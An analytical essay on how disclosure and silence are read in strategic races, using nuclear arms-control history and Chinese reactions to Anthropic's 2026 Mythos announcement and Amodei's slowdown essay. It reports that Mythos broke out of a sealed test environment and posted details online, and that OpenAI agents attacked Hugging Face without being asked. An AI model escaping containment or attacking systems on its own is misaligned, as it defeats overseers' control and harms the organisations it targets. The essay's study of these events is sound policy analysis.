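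How decisive a race is may depend on what the rivals believe, and a disclosure can change those beliefs too. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, the Americans could forecast roughly how long the work would take, and funding rose sharply. An AI company that publishes evidence that more computing power reliably yields a better system could likewise persuade a rival that small advantages matter, without revealing who is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can add to risk in this way. But both states in their model know the true decisiveness from the start, so the effect of changing beliefs is an extrapolation.

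Both race models also treat the information condition as given, so nobody in them decides whether to publish. The public condition means perfect knowledge of the rival, but real disclosures are less exact. As Rendall and colleagues point out, AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles, and measurements of its capability are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments may read the same scores and disagree about who is ahead. A disclosure could then leave both sides believing that the race is close when it is not.

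### Openness about what?

Race models include only one kind of information, the rival's capability, but developers can be open about some matters and closed about others. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, considers several kinds of openness separately and judges them very differently. Each kind of openness changes a different part of the race model.

He thinks openness about safety techniques is plainly good, as long as it does not reveal too much else. In the model, better techniques would reduce how much speed a team loses by being careful. If sharing them halved that loss for both sides, the leader with a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1 could raise its safety level from 0.2 to 0.4.

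Bostrom also generally welcomes openness about a project's goals, plans and governance. Competitors who expect to gain from a rival's success have less reason to put speed before safety, so he favours measures such as joint research ventures, holdings in each other's stock and pledges to develop advanced AI for the common good. These would lower enmity, and in the earlier example, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.25 quadrupled the leader's safety. However, the rival has to believe the stated goals.

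In the long run, Bostrom worries most about openness in science and source code, because it makes the final stage of the race closer. He imagines a developer that needs six months to add controls to a finished system. If a competitor is less than six months behind, the developer would lose its lead by adding them. The model represents this closer race as a smaller gap. If a knowledge spillover reduced the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 at an enmity of 1, the leader's safety would also halve. Bostrom adds that publishing early may do little harm, since the information would probably have spread anyway before it mattered. But a developer that remains free to stop sharing later cannot use its present openness as a firm promise to share.

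He sees both benefits and risks in openness about capabilities. It lets outsiders prepare for what is coming, and they may invest in control when the danger is real. It also lets governments see when to step in and take over a leading project, which might be good or bad. But he cites the model by Armstrong and colleagues as a reason to think that revealing capabilities could worsen a race even if it gives away no technique. Later work by Emery-Xu and colleagues makes that objection conditional. The objection is strongest late in a race, when developers know what works and small leads matter.

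Bostrom's judgments here all depend on a developer being able to reveal one kind of information without revealing much of another. Dangerous-capability evaluations often don't allow this, since the same scores are evidence of both care and capability.

### How a rival reads silence

Publishing nothing may not be safer for a developer, because rivals draw conclusions from silence too. The standard theory of how they do so comes from economics. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) describes a salesman who has data about a product's quality and may hide any of it but cannot lie, for instance because the buyer can check his claims. Milgrom shows that the buyer will assume anything hidden is unfavourable, and that the salesman's best response is to reveal everything. Grossman (1981) gives essentially the same argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about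 Product Quality*.

Suppose five AI developers deserve scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 for how careful they are. If all stay silent, an observer assumes the average, 60. The developers at 80 and 100 would look better if they published, so they do, and the average of those still silent falls to 40. Now the developer at 60 gains by publishing, which lowers the average to 30, and then the developer at 40 does the same. Only the developer at 20 stays silent, and everyone can tell from its silence that it is the least careful.

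This breaks down when disclosure harms the developer. Suppose each developer loses the equivalent of 25 points by publishing, because it reveals trade secrets or helps a rival. The developers at 80 and 100 still publish. The developer at 60 is reasonably careful, but publishing would leave it with 35. It does better by staying silent, because outsiders can't tell it apart from the worst developer and assume it is at 40, the average of the three that stay silent.

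The chain of reasoning can also fail if the observer is unsure whether the developer has anything to reveal. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's quality tests are sometimes inconclusive, so a seller with a bad result can keep quiet and look like one with no clear result. This applies readily to AI developers, who may have no firm result to publish.

The accident official in the opening example, who judged a silent company by how often careful and careless companies publish, would therefore want to know what companies lose by publishing. Suppose that 30 out of 100 developers are careless and never disclose, while 90 per cent of the 70 careful ones do. Then 30 careless developers and seven careful ones are silent, so the probability that a silent developer is careless is 30/37, or 81 per cent. If developers lose a lot by disclosing and only 20 per cent of the careful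 ones do it, 56 careful developers are silent and the probability falls to 30/86, or 35 per cent. The official then learns almost nothing from silence, since she already put the probability of carelessness at 30 per cent.

The result depends entirely on the disclosure rates, which an official in Beijing would have to guess for American companies. She might reasonably expect high rates where the law requires publication, but a national security exemption would lower them for the projects that concern her most. The result also assumes that readers are good at this kind of inference, which laboratory experiments can test.

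### Two meanings of silence

Milgrom's theory also requires everyone to agree on which news is good, and AI disclosures do not meet that condition. A buyer wants high quality and the salesman wants to show it, so a buyer who is told nothing and assumes the worst assumes low quality. If an AI developer says nothing, a rival's official who fears an accident suspects recklessness, while her colleague who fears dominance suspects that the developer is hiding a powerful system.

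Silence can make a rival more suspicious of both carelessness and a hidden lead. Suppose that, of 100 developers, 30 are careless, 20 are careful and have a large lead, and 50 are careful and have no lead. The careless ones never publish safety evidence. The careful ones without a lead publish 90 per cent of the time, but those with a lead publish only 20 per cent of the time, because their evidence would show how far ahead they are. That leaves 51 silent developers, of whom 30 are careless, 16 are careful with a large lead and five are careful with no lead. Silence therefore raises the probability that a developer is careless from 30 to 59 per cent, and the probability that it has a large lead from 20 to 31 per cent.

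In the opening example, silence slightly reassured the official who defends the country's networks, because he expected the owner of a flaw-finding model to announce it fairly often. Silence would alarm him instead if developers with a lead were less likely to publish than developers without one. Which assumption is right depends on what the developer wants. A company looking for customers has reason to advertise a strong model. A government may show its strength to deter rivals, and Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953 as examples. But a government may also hide a lead so that nobody tries to catch up, or hide weakness, which makes secrecy around a real AI project hard to interpret.

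Partial disclosure has a similar problem. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst fact he has heard. Anyone reading a system card that covers ten of forty tests might apply the same rule to the missing thirty. But one official would suppose that the developer had hidden failures of control, and the other that it had hidden its most impressive results.

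A developer with a lead could escape this if it could publish evidence of care that did not show the lead. Suppose such evidence existed, and careful developers with a lead therefore published 90 per cent of the time, like other careful developers. Only two of them would be silent, along with 30 careless developers and five careful ones without a lead. A silent developer would have an 81 per cent chance of being careless and only a 5 per cent chance of having a guarded lead, so silence would again be strong evidence of carelessness. The official who fears dominance would be less suspicious of silence, but he would have learned nothing about the capabilities of the developers that published.

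## The historical record: Iraq, nuclear secrecy and missile defence

Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov guessed from a gap in American journals that the United States was trying to build an atomic bomb. In 1940 he and his colleague Konstantin Petrzhak had found that uranium atoms sometimes split with no outside trigger, and had reported it in the American journal *Physical Review*. Two years later, while serving in the air force near Voronezh, Flerov looked for replies in the university library there and found none. The journals carried almost nothing on nuclear fission, and the best-known people in the field had stopped publishing on it. In April he wrote to Stalin that this silence was the best proof of how hard foreign scientists were working on the problem.

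Flerov was right. In 1940 American physicists had begun sending papers on fission to a committee, which held back anything that might help Germany. This protected technical results, but an attentive reader could tell from the missing papers that the Americans had something to hide. Flerov could infer this because he knew the same physicists had rushed to publish in 1939 and were unlikely to have all lost interest at once. If they had always worked in secret, he could have learned very little from their silence in 1942.

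His letter probably mattered less than the story suggests. Soviet spies in Britain had already obtained a secret British report that judged a bomb feasible, so Moscow did not depend on his warning. Suspicion of an American bomb led the government to restart uranium research later in 1942, but only on a small scale. The bombing of Hiroshima prompted Stalin to set up a committee, on 20 August 1945, that turned the research into a national crash programme.

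### Iraq's two secrets

Sixty years later American officials reasoned in much the same way about Iraq and were wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and to admit inspectors. By 1996 Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes. But it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, and it continued to obstruct the inspectors.

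Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Iraq obstructed the inspectors because of what they might have found besides weapons programmes. The United States was helping Saddam Hussein's domestic opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors needed to search Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. But he also lived there, and a search would have revealed how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. Almost all the visits that Iraq blocked involved places like these. On tapes captured later, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

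Senior American officials took the refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. Some intelligence analysts pointed out that Saddam might also be worried about his own security, but this had little effect. The intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons, almost entirely on presumption. They knew that Iraq was good at hiding things, so an inspector's failure to find weapons did not surprise them and could hardly have changed their minds.

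Iraq had concealed the extent of its nuclear programme before 1991, and for years afterwards it hid most of its biological weapons programme, which came to light only because Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. Because of this record, Iraq's later denials had almost no credibility. In December 2002 it submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages saying it had no banned weapons. The United States dismissed the declaration as incomplete and invaded three months later.

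Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors could have prevented the war if Iraq had been able to admit them safely, because enough inspectors could have watched every possible site at far lower cost than an invasion. They point to the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion and, despite an insurgency, established that the weapons were gone. But the survey group worked in an occupied country. UN inspectors also returned to Iraq in November 2002 with much better access than before and found no stockpiles, but the invasion went ahead. If some American leaders wanted Saddam gone whatever the inspectors reported, no level of openness would have satisfied them.

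Investigators after the war also attributed the obstruction to Saddam's wish to make Iran and his enemies at home believe he might still have the weapons. Coe and Vaynman reject this explanation and argue that Iraq obstructed inspections because they threatened the regime. A ruler could easily have had both motives, though the choice of sites that Iraq closed fits the threat to the regime better. Under either explanation, the Americans were trying to infer whether Iraq had weapons from behaviour that also protected another secret. The American physicists of 1942, by contrast, had fallen silent only because of the bomb, so Flerov could guess correctly from their silence.

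### Seven inspections or three

The nuclear powers understood early that inspections would reveal more than they were meant to. A 1951 CIA report, which Coe and Vaynman cite, said that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room to hide weapons but expose more American secrets. It also considered which side would gain more from such "collateral" information. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, a plan to let each side fly over the other's territory. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of attempts at nuclear cooperation between great powers, says the proposal was meant to show that neither side was preparing for war. The Soviet Union refused, and Nikita Khrushchev thought the plan was a cover for spying.

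Soviet secrecy at the time hid the fact that Khrushchev had almost none of the long-range missiles he had boasted of. The American Prospect (1994) reports that a US intelligence estimate in 1961 found only a few, all at one test site and on low alert, while the United States had more than 3,400 deliverable nuclear bombs. That autumn Roswell Gilpatric, a senior Pentagon official, announced in a speech that American forces were far superior. Historians often cite the exposure of this gap as one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the following year.

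By early 1963 the American and Soviet governments were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could detect explosions in the air or under water from a distance, but they could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so someone would have to visit suspicious sites. As Daley recounts, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven. Each side thought the other was being unreasonable. Khrushchev believed American representatives had told his own that three would be enough, which the Americans denied. He felt he had made a concession that displeased his colleagues, and that the Americans had then asked for more.

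No seismologist had worked out either number. Much of the American argument was about a way of cheating called cavity decoupling, in which a country muffles a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a very large underground chamber. The method was real, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock, the digging, and the other traces the country would leave. Opponents of a ban assumed everything would go well for the cheating country, while supporters stressed how hard the job would be and what would follow if someone noticed it.

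Four more visits a year seem unlikely to have ruined Soviet security, especially as American satellites had already found the missiles. Nor would the extra visits have made cheating impossible. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and Khrushchev had to justify any foreign inspector to his own military. The fear of spying helped keep the Soviet offer low, but politics in both capitals probably did at least as much to prevent a compromise.

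The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Both countries moved their testing underground and continued for decades. Later improvements in detection have not fully settled the matter. According to Daley, an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and trying out methods that were later used in the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That system monitors the ground, oceans and air for explosions worldwide, and samples the atmosphere for radioactive particles. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has still not entered into force.

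### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

On 23 March 1983 Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to develop defences that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". He presented the project, later named the Strategic Defense Initiative, as a way to stop relying on the threat of mutual destruction alone to prevent nuclear war. He admitted in the same speech that other countries might see such defences as aggressive if they were combined with offensive weapons. Within days he tried to reassure the Soviet Union by suggesting that the United States might one day give it the technology, so that neither side need fear the other's missiles.

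Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, replied in *Pravda* later that month. He noted that the United States was also building new offensive missiles, and called the plan a bid to disarm the Soviet Union in the face of the American nuclear threat. An imperfect shield could be more useful to an attacker than to a defender. To use invented numbers, suppose that a shield stops 80 per cent of the missiles that reach it. If the Soviet Union launched 1,000 missiles in a first strike, 200 would get through, and the shield would hardly matter. But if the United States struck first and left the Soviet Union with 50 missiles, only ten would get through.

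Reagan repeated the offer to Mikhail Gorbachev at their summit in Reykjavik in October 1986. Gorbachev said he could not take it seriously, because the United States would not even share oil-drilling equipment or milking machines. The two men came close to agreeing on enormous cuts in nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down because Gorbachev wanted to confine work on missile defence to the laboratory for ten years and Reagan refused.

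Most historians think Reagan meant his promise to share the missile shield. But a later president would have had to keep it, years after the United States had built the shield and gained whatever advantage it gave. American export controls, already in force, suggested that no president would. Many of Reagan's own officials also disliked the idea of sharing, because anyone who knows how a shield works is better placed to get through it.

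In early 1987 Gorbachev dropped limits on missile defence as a condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but the Soviet Union kept that condition for cuts in long-range nuclear weapons until September 1989. The offer to share the technology seems to have had little to do with either concession. Soviet scientists had been telling Gorbachev that decoys and extra warheads would defeat the system at much lower cost, and Congress was limiting the programme's funding. As far as anyone can tell, his fear of dominance eased because he came to doubt that the system would work, and he still did not trust the promise to share it.

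Military exercises provide a larger sample of misread signals. IDA, an American defence research institute, counted more than 200 land-based nuclear exercises by the United States and the Soviet Union between 1950 and 1990. It found that the other side rarely received the intended message and often received unintended ones. NATO preferred two-sided field exercises with no predetermined outcome, while the Warsaw Pact favoured scripted problem-solving drills, and Soviet logistics exercises often moved real nuclear weapons. An observer who assumed that the other side trained the way his own did could easily have misread an exercise. However, these were mostly demonstrations of strength, and a message about safety might have been understood better.

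### Telling Moscow about nuclear locks

Of these cases, American efforts to make permissive action links known to the Soviet Union are the closest to an AI safety disclosure. These locks block the circuits that arm a nuclear weapon until someone enters the right code. The immediate reason for them was what American officials found when they toured NATO's bases in Europe. German and Turkish pilots were on alert in aircraft loaded with working American bombs, and the only visible American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. One sentry said he would shoot any pilot who tried to take off without authority, and a visitor told him to shoot the bomb instead.

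The Executive Office of the President's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) set out a crash programme to fit locks, called permissive links, to nuclear weapons in Europe. At a public arms control conference in Michigan that December, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, disclosed that the locks existed and explained their purpose and roughly what they did, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar.

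The government kept the engineering secret. An admiral who testified to Congress in 1976 repeatedly declined to explain the locks in detail because the material was highly classified. Designers had learned to bury the lock deep inside the weapon so nobody could wire around it, and later models permanently disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes. A full description might therefore have revealed something about how the warhead was built or helped a thief defeat the lock. The United States did offer design details to other nuclear powers, and approached the Soviet Union as early as 1971. According to one former American official, the Soviets were not interested and relied instead on people who watched other people. A former Soviet general later implied that his country had some kind of technical controls.

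None of this shows that the locks reassured Soviet leaders, and it would be hard to credit American openness with any controls they did adopt, because they had their own worries about unauthorised use. The Cuban missile crisis increased those worries, and Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, treats them as central to how Moscow managed nuclear weapons among its allies.

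A Soviet official who had taken the American announcement at face value would also have been too confident, because it described a real safety measure but gave little indication of how widely the armed forces used it. In 1974, during an armed conflict between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, the US defence secretary learned that many of the American battlefield weapons in the region had no such locks. Fitting the rest took two more years. In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical combination locks.

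The locks had military value as well as safety benefits. The American military resisted them for years but eventually accepted them because they made the weapons easier to use. In a crisis, commanders could spread locked weapons among many sites, making them harder for an enemy to destroy or capture, without losing control of them. A Soviet planner could reasonably have seen this as bad news, much as a better-controlled AI system may worry a rival who fears being dominated.

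RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats the locks as a precedent for helping a competitor become safer out of self-interest, and adds that earlier contact between experts can make such help possible. It also warns that helping China make its AI safer could advance China's AI capabilities. It therefore suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical subjects and discuss risk-management procedures or incident reporting. The history partly supports this advice, since the United States could freely describe what the locks were for and became cautious only about how they were built. But a description that leaves out how a safeguard is built may not convince anyone that it works.

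### Agreements that both sides could accept

Some rivals avoided the problem by limiting only what they could already see. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships without any inspections. As Coe and Vaynman show, the British Admiralty thought inspection unnecessary for counting ships or measuring the size of their guns, and the French observed that it was difficult to start building a battleship secretly. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, because conscripts and civilian aeroplanes could quickly become military forces. Intrusive supervision had already worked in Germany after the First World War, but inspections can alarm an ally by revealing weakness as well as a rival by revealing strength. Britain opposed such supervision for itself, largely because its own stocks of war material were dangerously low. Ministers feared that France,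 which relied on a British guarantee against Germany, would find out that the guarantee was worth little.

SALT I, the pair of agreements the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, relied on satellites in the same way. It capped missile launchers and missile defences, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide launchers from them. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, a study of how new technology affects arms control, explains that this kind of arrangement is easy to accept because satellites photograph an enemy's bases with or without a treaty. Using the pictures to check compliance therefore exposes nothing new.

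Because SALT I relied on satellites for verification, it could limit only what they could count. A satellite photograph shows a missile silo but not how many warheads are on the missile inside. The agreement froze the number of launchers but not warheads, and both countries went on to fit several warheads to each missile. A limit on the number of large AI data centres could leave a similar gap.

Verification of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty could not rely on satellites, because the banned missiles were small and sat on mobile launchers that could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused because it believed that inspectors would study its other weapons. American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal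 either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors walk through plants that held secrets about stealth aircraft, radar and manufacturing. The CIA even recommended giving up inspections.

Both sides changed their minds in the second round, but for different reasons. The Americans narrowed their request to close monitoring of a single missile factory. They also found a way to check the missiles leaving it, using a sensor that identified the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. They knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations but judged that the scheme would catch enough. Political leaders in Moscow concluded that the generals who opposed inspection were mainly protecting themselves from embarrassment over waste and incompetence, and that inspectors would do little to weaken the Soviet military.

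*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* notes that American and Soviet inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component, which both governments quietly accepted. The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, but the treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

The INF Treaty is the most encouraging of these cases for AI, because the negotiators eased the trade-off by giving up general access and asking only to check whether objects leaving through one gate were banned missiles. They could do this because they already knew what a banned missile looked like. No sensor can yet recognise a dangerous AI model as it leaves a data centre, and a model's owner can copy it without moving anything through a gate.

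### How far the cases can be trusted

Scholars study these episodes because information visibly mattered in them, so the episodes are a poor sample. A disclosure that reassured a rival would have prevented a quarrel and left little for historians to find. Coe and Vaynman chose their cases to cover different periods, weapons and kinds of state, and calculate that the arms races involved account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That shows how much was at stake, but a handful of negotiations still provides few independent tests.

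In most of these cases, several things also changed at once. Between the two rounds of INF talks, the inspectors' task became narrower, but the Soviet Union also got a new leader, Gorbachev, who wanted to spend less on weapons and improve relations with the West. Historians cannot test whether he would have accepted the old inspection plan. The records are also uneven. Captured tapes offer an unusual view of what Saddam feared, but internal Soviet discussions are harder to obtain than American ones, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge. Judgments about how Soviet leaders read American messages therefore often rest on speeches and memoirs by people who had reasons to present themselves well.

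Most of the cases are also about the fear of dominance. Iraq's neighbours and the United States feared what Saddam would do with weapons under his control, and Flerov feared an enemy's bomb. Only the locks were meant chiefly to prevent a disaster that no government wanted, and they are the case with the least evidence of how the rival reacted. The historical record therefore offers much more evidence about how disclosures alarm a rival than about how well they calm a fear of accidents.

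The nuclear rivals also had the advantage that a little cheating would have gained neither of them much. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers of long-range missiles, and each side could destroy the other even after suffering an attack. In AI, if a modest lead could grow into a lasting monopoly, the laggard would, as Daley points out, welcome advance warning of the leader's training runs, but the leader would lose by giving it.

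Unequal rivals have still reached agreements. The United States was far ahead in 1963 but signed the partial test ban, which let it continue testing underground. In the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States did. A deal is evidently possible when the stronger side can spare what it gives up, but neither treaty required a state to surrender a lead it expected to be decisive.

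## How China read American safety disclosures in 2026

Two publications from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, come closer than the nuclear cases to showing how a rival reads a disclosure about AI. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model and declined to sell it to the public, and in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry to slow down. Both publications gave Chinese readers evidence of caution, but the first also revealed a new capability, and the second openly stated a wish to stay ahead of China, which gave those readers reasons for alarm.

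### What Anthropic disclosed about Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to its *System Card* (2026), the model can find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Goldstein, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, recounts that company engineers with no formal security training could ask for an attack in the evening and find a working one the next morning. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of flaws, 99 per cent of them still unrepaired. Foreign readers also had an independent assessment from Britain's AI Security Institute, which judged the model a step up from other leading systems, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*.

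Anthropic withheld the model mainly because these skills would help attackers as well as defenders. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models, did not require this. The system card also covers the risk of accidents. For the first time, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before staff could use it widely. It also let outside groups, including government bodies, run their own tests. It judged the risk from misaligned behaviour to be very low but higher than for its earlier models, and disclosed that Mythos had broken out of a sealed test environment and posted details of the escape online.

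Some of the cautious statements also revealed information about the pace of American progress. Anthropic wrote that Mythos had improved by more than the earlier trend would predict. It concluded that AI-accelerated research had not caused the jump, but it was less confident of this than it had been for any previous model. A careful developer ought to report such a doubt, but a Chinese planner could read it as a hint that American AI might soon speed up its own development, making the American lead much harder to close.

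The disclosures gave competitors little knowledge they could use. Anthropic described its training data only in general terms, as a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and material generated by other models. Chinese commentators wrote mostly about the model's hacking skills, which Anthropic covered in seven pages of the system card and in a separate technical post. About ninety pages of the card assess whether the model behaves as its makers intend.

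Anthropic restricts Mythos to selected organisations, which use it for defensive security work under Project Glasswing. The 11 founding partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. About 40 other organisations joined them, but no Chinese companies took part. Before Glasswing, in September 2025, Anthropic had barred users in China and any firm with majority Chinese ownership, wherever it operated, according to the company's testimony to the US Senate (Chhabra, 2025).

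### Sympathy, suspicion and a security gap

ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* collects early Chinese reactions in translation. Some people in China call Claude the "anti-China AI" because of Amodei's views, but the country's technology press treated the announcement with a kind of grudging respect, and few writers loudly doubted the model's abilities. A pseudonymous writer for the technology outlet GeekPark defended the decision to withhold the model, arguing that people would strengthen their defences only if someone made the threat public, but that releasing the capability itself could set off a catastrophe. An anonymous security researcher told another outlet that it made sense to give big companies a head start, because models like Mythos would let people with little skill attempt attacks that had once taken experts months.

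Founder Park, which belongs to GeekPark, was much more critical. Its writer imagined Amodei warning that evil nations were six months to a year behind, and then protecting companies in order of how much they paid and how well they shared his values. The writer also expected weaker laboratories to fall further behind the leaders once the best models were no longer on sale, because they could not use them for distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities. Cyber Zen Heart, a popular technology account, noted that once their free credits ran out, Glasswing's members would pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens to use Mythos. The account accepted that Anthropic was worried about safety but thought it was also showing off its pricing power.

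Most of these commentators questioned why Anthropic was withholding the model but accepted what it said the model could do. They gave the company less credit for its caution while taking the capability just as seriously. Suspecting a sales pitch therefore does not seem to have reassured them, as it might have if they had thought the model's abilities were exaggerated.

China-based analysts at IDC, a consulting firm, gave the bleakest assessment. Glasswing's members could use Mythos to find flaws, repair them and share what they learned, while Chinese security companies had to work alone. Chinese banks, power companies, hospitals and government offices rely on much of the software in which Mythos had found serious flaws. The analysts expected these organisations to stay exposed for longer, and the gap between Chinese and foreign security technology to widen. Their reasoning was much like that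 of the network official in the opening example.

IDC's analysts probably overstated the exclusion. When the Linux Foundation or Microsoft repairs a flaw, Chinese users can normally install the repair too. But a published repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, and Just Security notes that organisations often take weeks or months to install it. Glasswing's members would also learn of many flaws before anyone in China did, and a Chinese official would have to consider how an American intelligence agency might use that time if it had the same information.

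### What officials reportedly feared

In August Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Chinese officials regarded Mythos as a potential offensive weapon. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* and The Standard both summarise the report. The officials also questioned why Anthropic refused China access even for ordinary purposes. They were drafting countermeasures, such as sanctions or restricted-entity listings, in case Washington acted against Chinese AI companies, but had no immediate plan to use them. According to The Standard, a White House spokesperson responded that the administration backed innovation to extend America's lead over other countries, which is unlikely to have reassured anyone who feared being outmatched.

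The two summaries rest on the same anonymous sources, so they do not confirm each other. The sources may be officials or people who talk to officials, and they may have had a motive for speaking. Xi Jinping was due in the United States on 24 September, and news that Beijing had countermeasures ready might have discouraged Washington from acting before then. The report is fair evidence that some people in the Chinese government held this fear, but it doesn't establish how many did or how senior they were. It also can't show that Anthropic's April announcement caused the fear, because other events before August could also have caused it. In June, for example, the US government cut off foreign access to Mythos altogether, according to The Next Web.

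On 13 September Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, published an essay that cited the capabilities of technology from Anthropic and OpenAI. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes his warning that "certain nations and organizations" could now find vulnerabilities at scale and carry out complex hacking, which put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He also feared that hostile forces would use AI against the country's political system. The hacking abilities he described are close to what Anthropic had disclosed about Mythos, but Anthropic had presented them as a reason for restraint. The essay is better evidence than comments from an unnamed source, because a minister's signed statement commits his government more. However, Chen's agency is responsible for finding foreign threats, and he might have issued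 a similar warning in any year.

This kind of alarm does not have to end in confrontation. Just Security expected Mythos to make Chinese companies race harder, through distillation or any other means, but also to give Beijing more reason to negotiate over AI security. Both responses were visible by August, when Chinese officials were drafting sanctions while hoping for a friendly tone at the coming talks.

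### Amodei's call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, known as recursive self-improvement, and this might outrun people's ability to control the results. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face in July without being asked to, and he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they had, but not to stop training models.

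Amodei promised that companies could do this "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That promise limited how far they could slow down. Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that Amodei thought American companies could safely slow only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, China might overtake them and could then "militarily dominate democracies". Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, lists the measures he proposed to protect the lead: tighter limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against smuggling and remote use of foreign data centres, and better protection against the theft of models.

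Amodei argues that the chip controls and the slowdown support each other, because a larger lead gives American companies more time to be careful. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead also makes the leader more careful. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and widening the lead to 0.3 raises this to 0.6. But if the effort to widen the lead also raises enmity to 0.75, safety falls back to 0.4. Amodei considers the benefit of a larger lead more than the risk of greater enmity. Bauschard, who accepts that the United States should keep up with China, warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it was running out of time, and that China might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI while it still could.

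Amodei left room for an agreement with China. He wanted any deal either to have strong verification or to be narrow enough that breaking it would not give a country a decisive military advantage. Joint testing standards or a ban on certain dangerous uses might qualify. He thought a general limit on the speed of AI development would be much harder, because either side would gain so much by cheating.

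### The replies from Beijing

On 14 September, two days after the essay appeared, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, the state newspaper *China Daily* called the proposals by American executives self-serving. It compared them to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list. *Global Times*, another state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China.

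Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), a Russian state outlet's version of a *Global Times* report, quotes Amodei's hope that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, found this hope hard to reconcile with Amodei's admission that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that technology companies gain by making AI look more powerful and dangerous than it is. His remark does not fit well with a warning the head of state security published the same day, which treated the danger as real.

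Also on 14 September, China published an updated AI safety framework that accepted one of Amodei's two reasons for caution, in the same week that Chinese state bodies condemned his essay. The Standardisation Administration had drafted it under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The framework said that AI was showing a tendency towards recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction might escape human control. Chinese officials seem to have reached this view independently, since a standards body could hardly have written such a document over a weekend in reply to Amodei.

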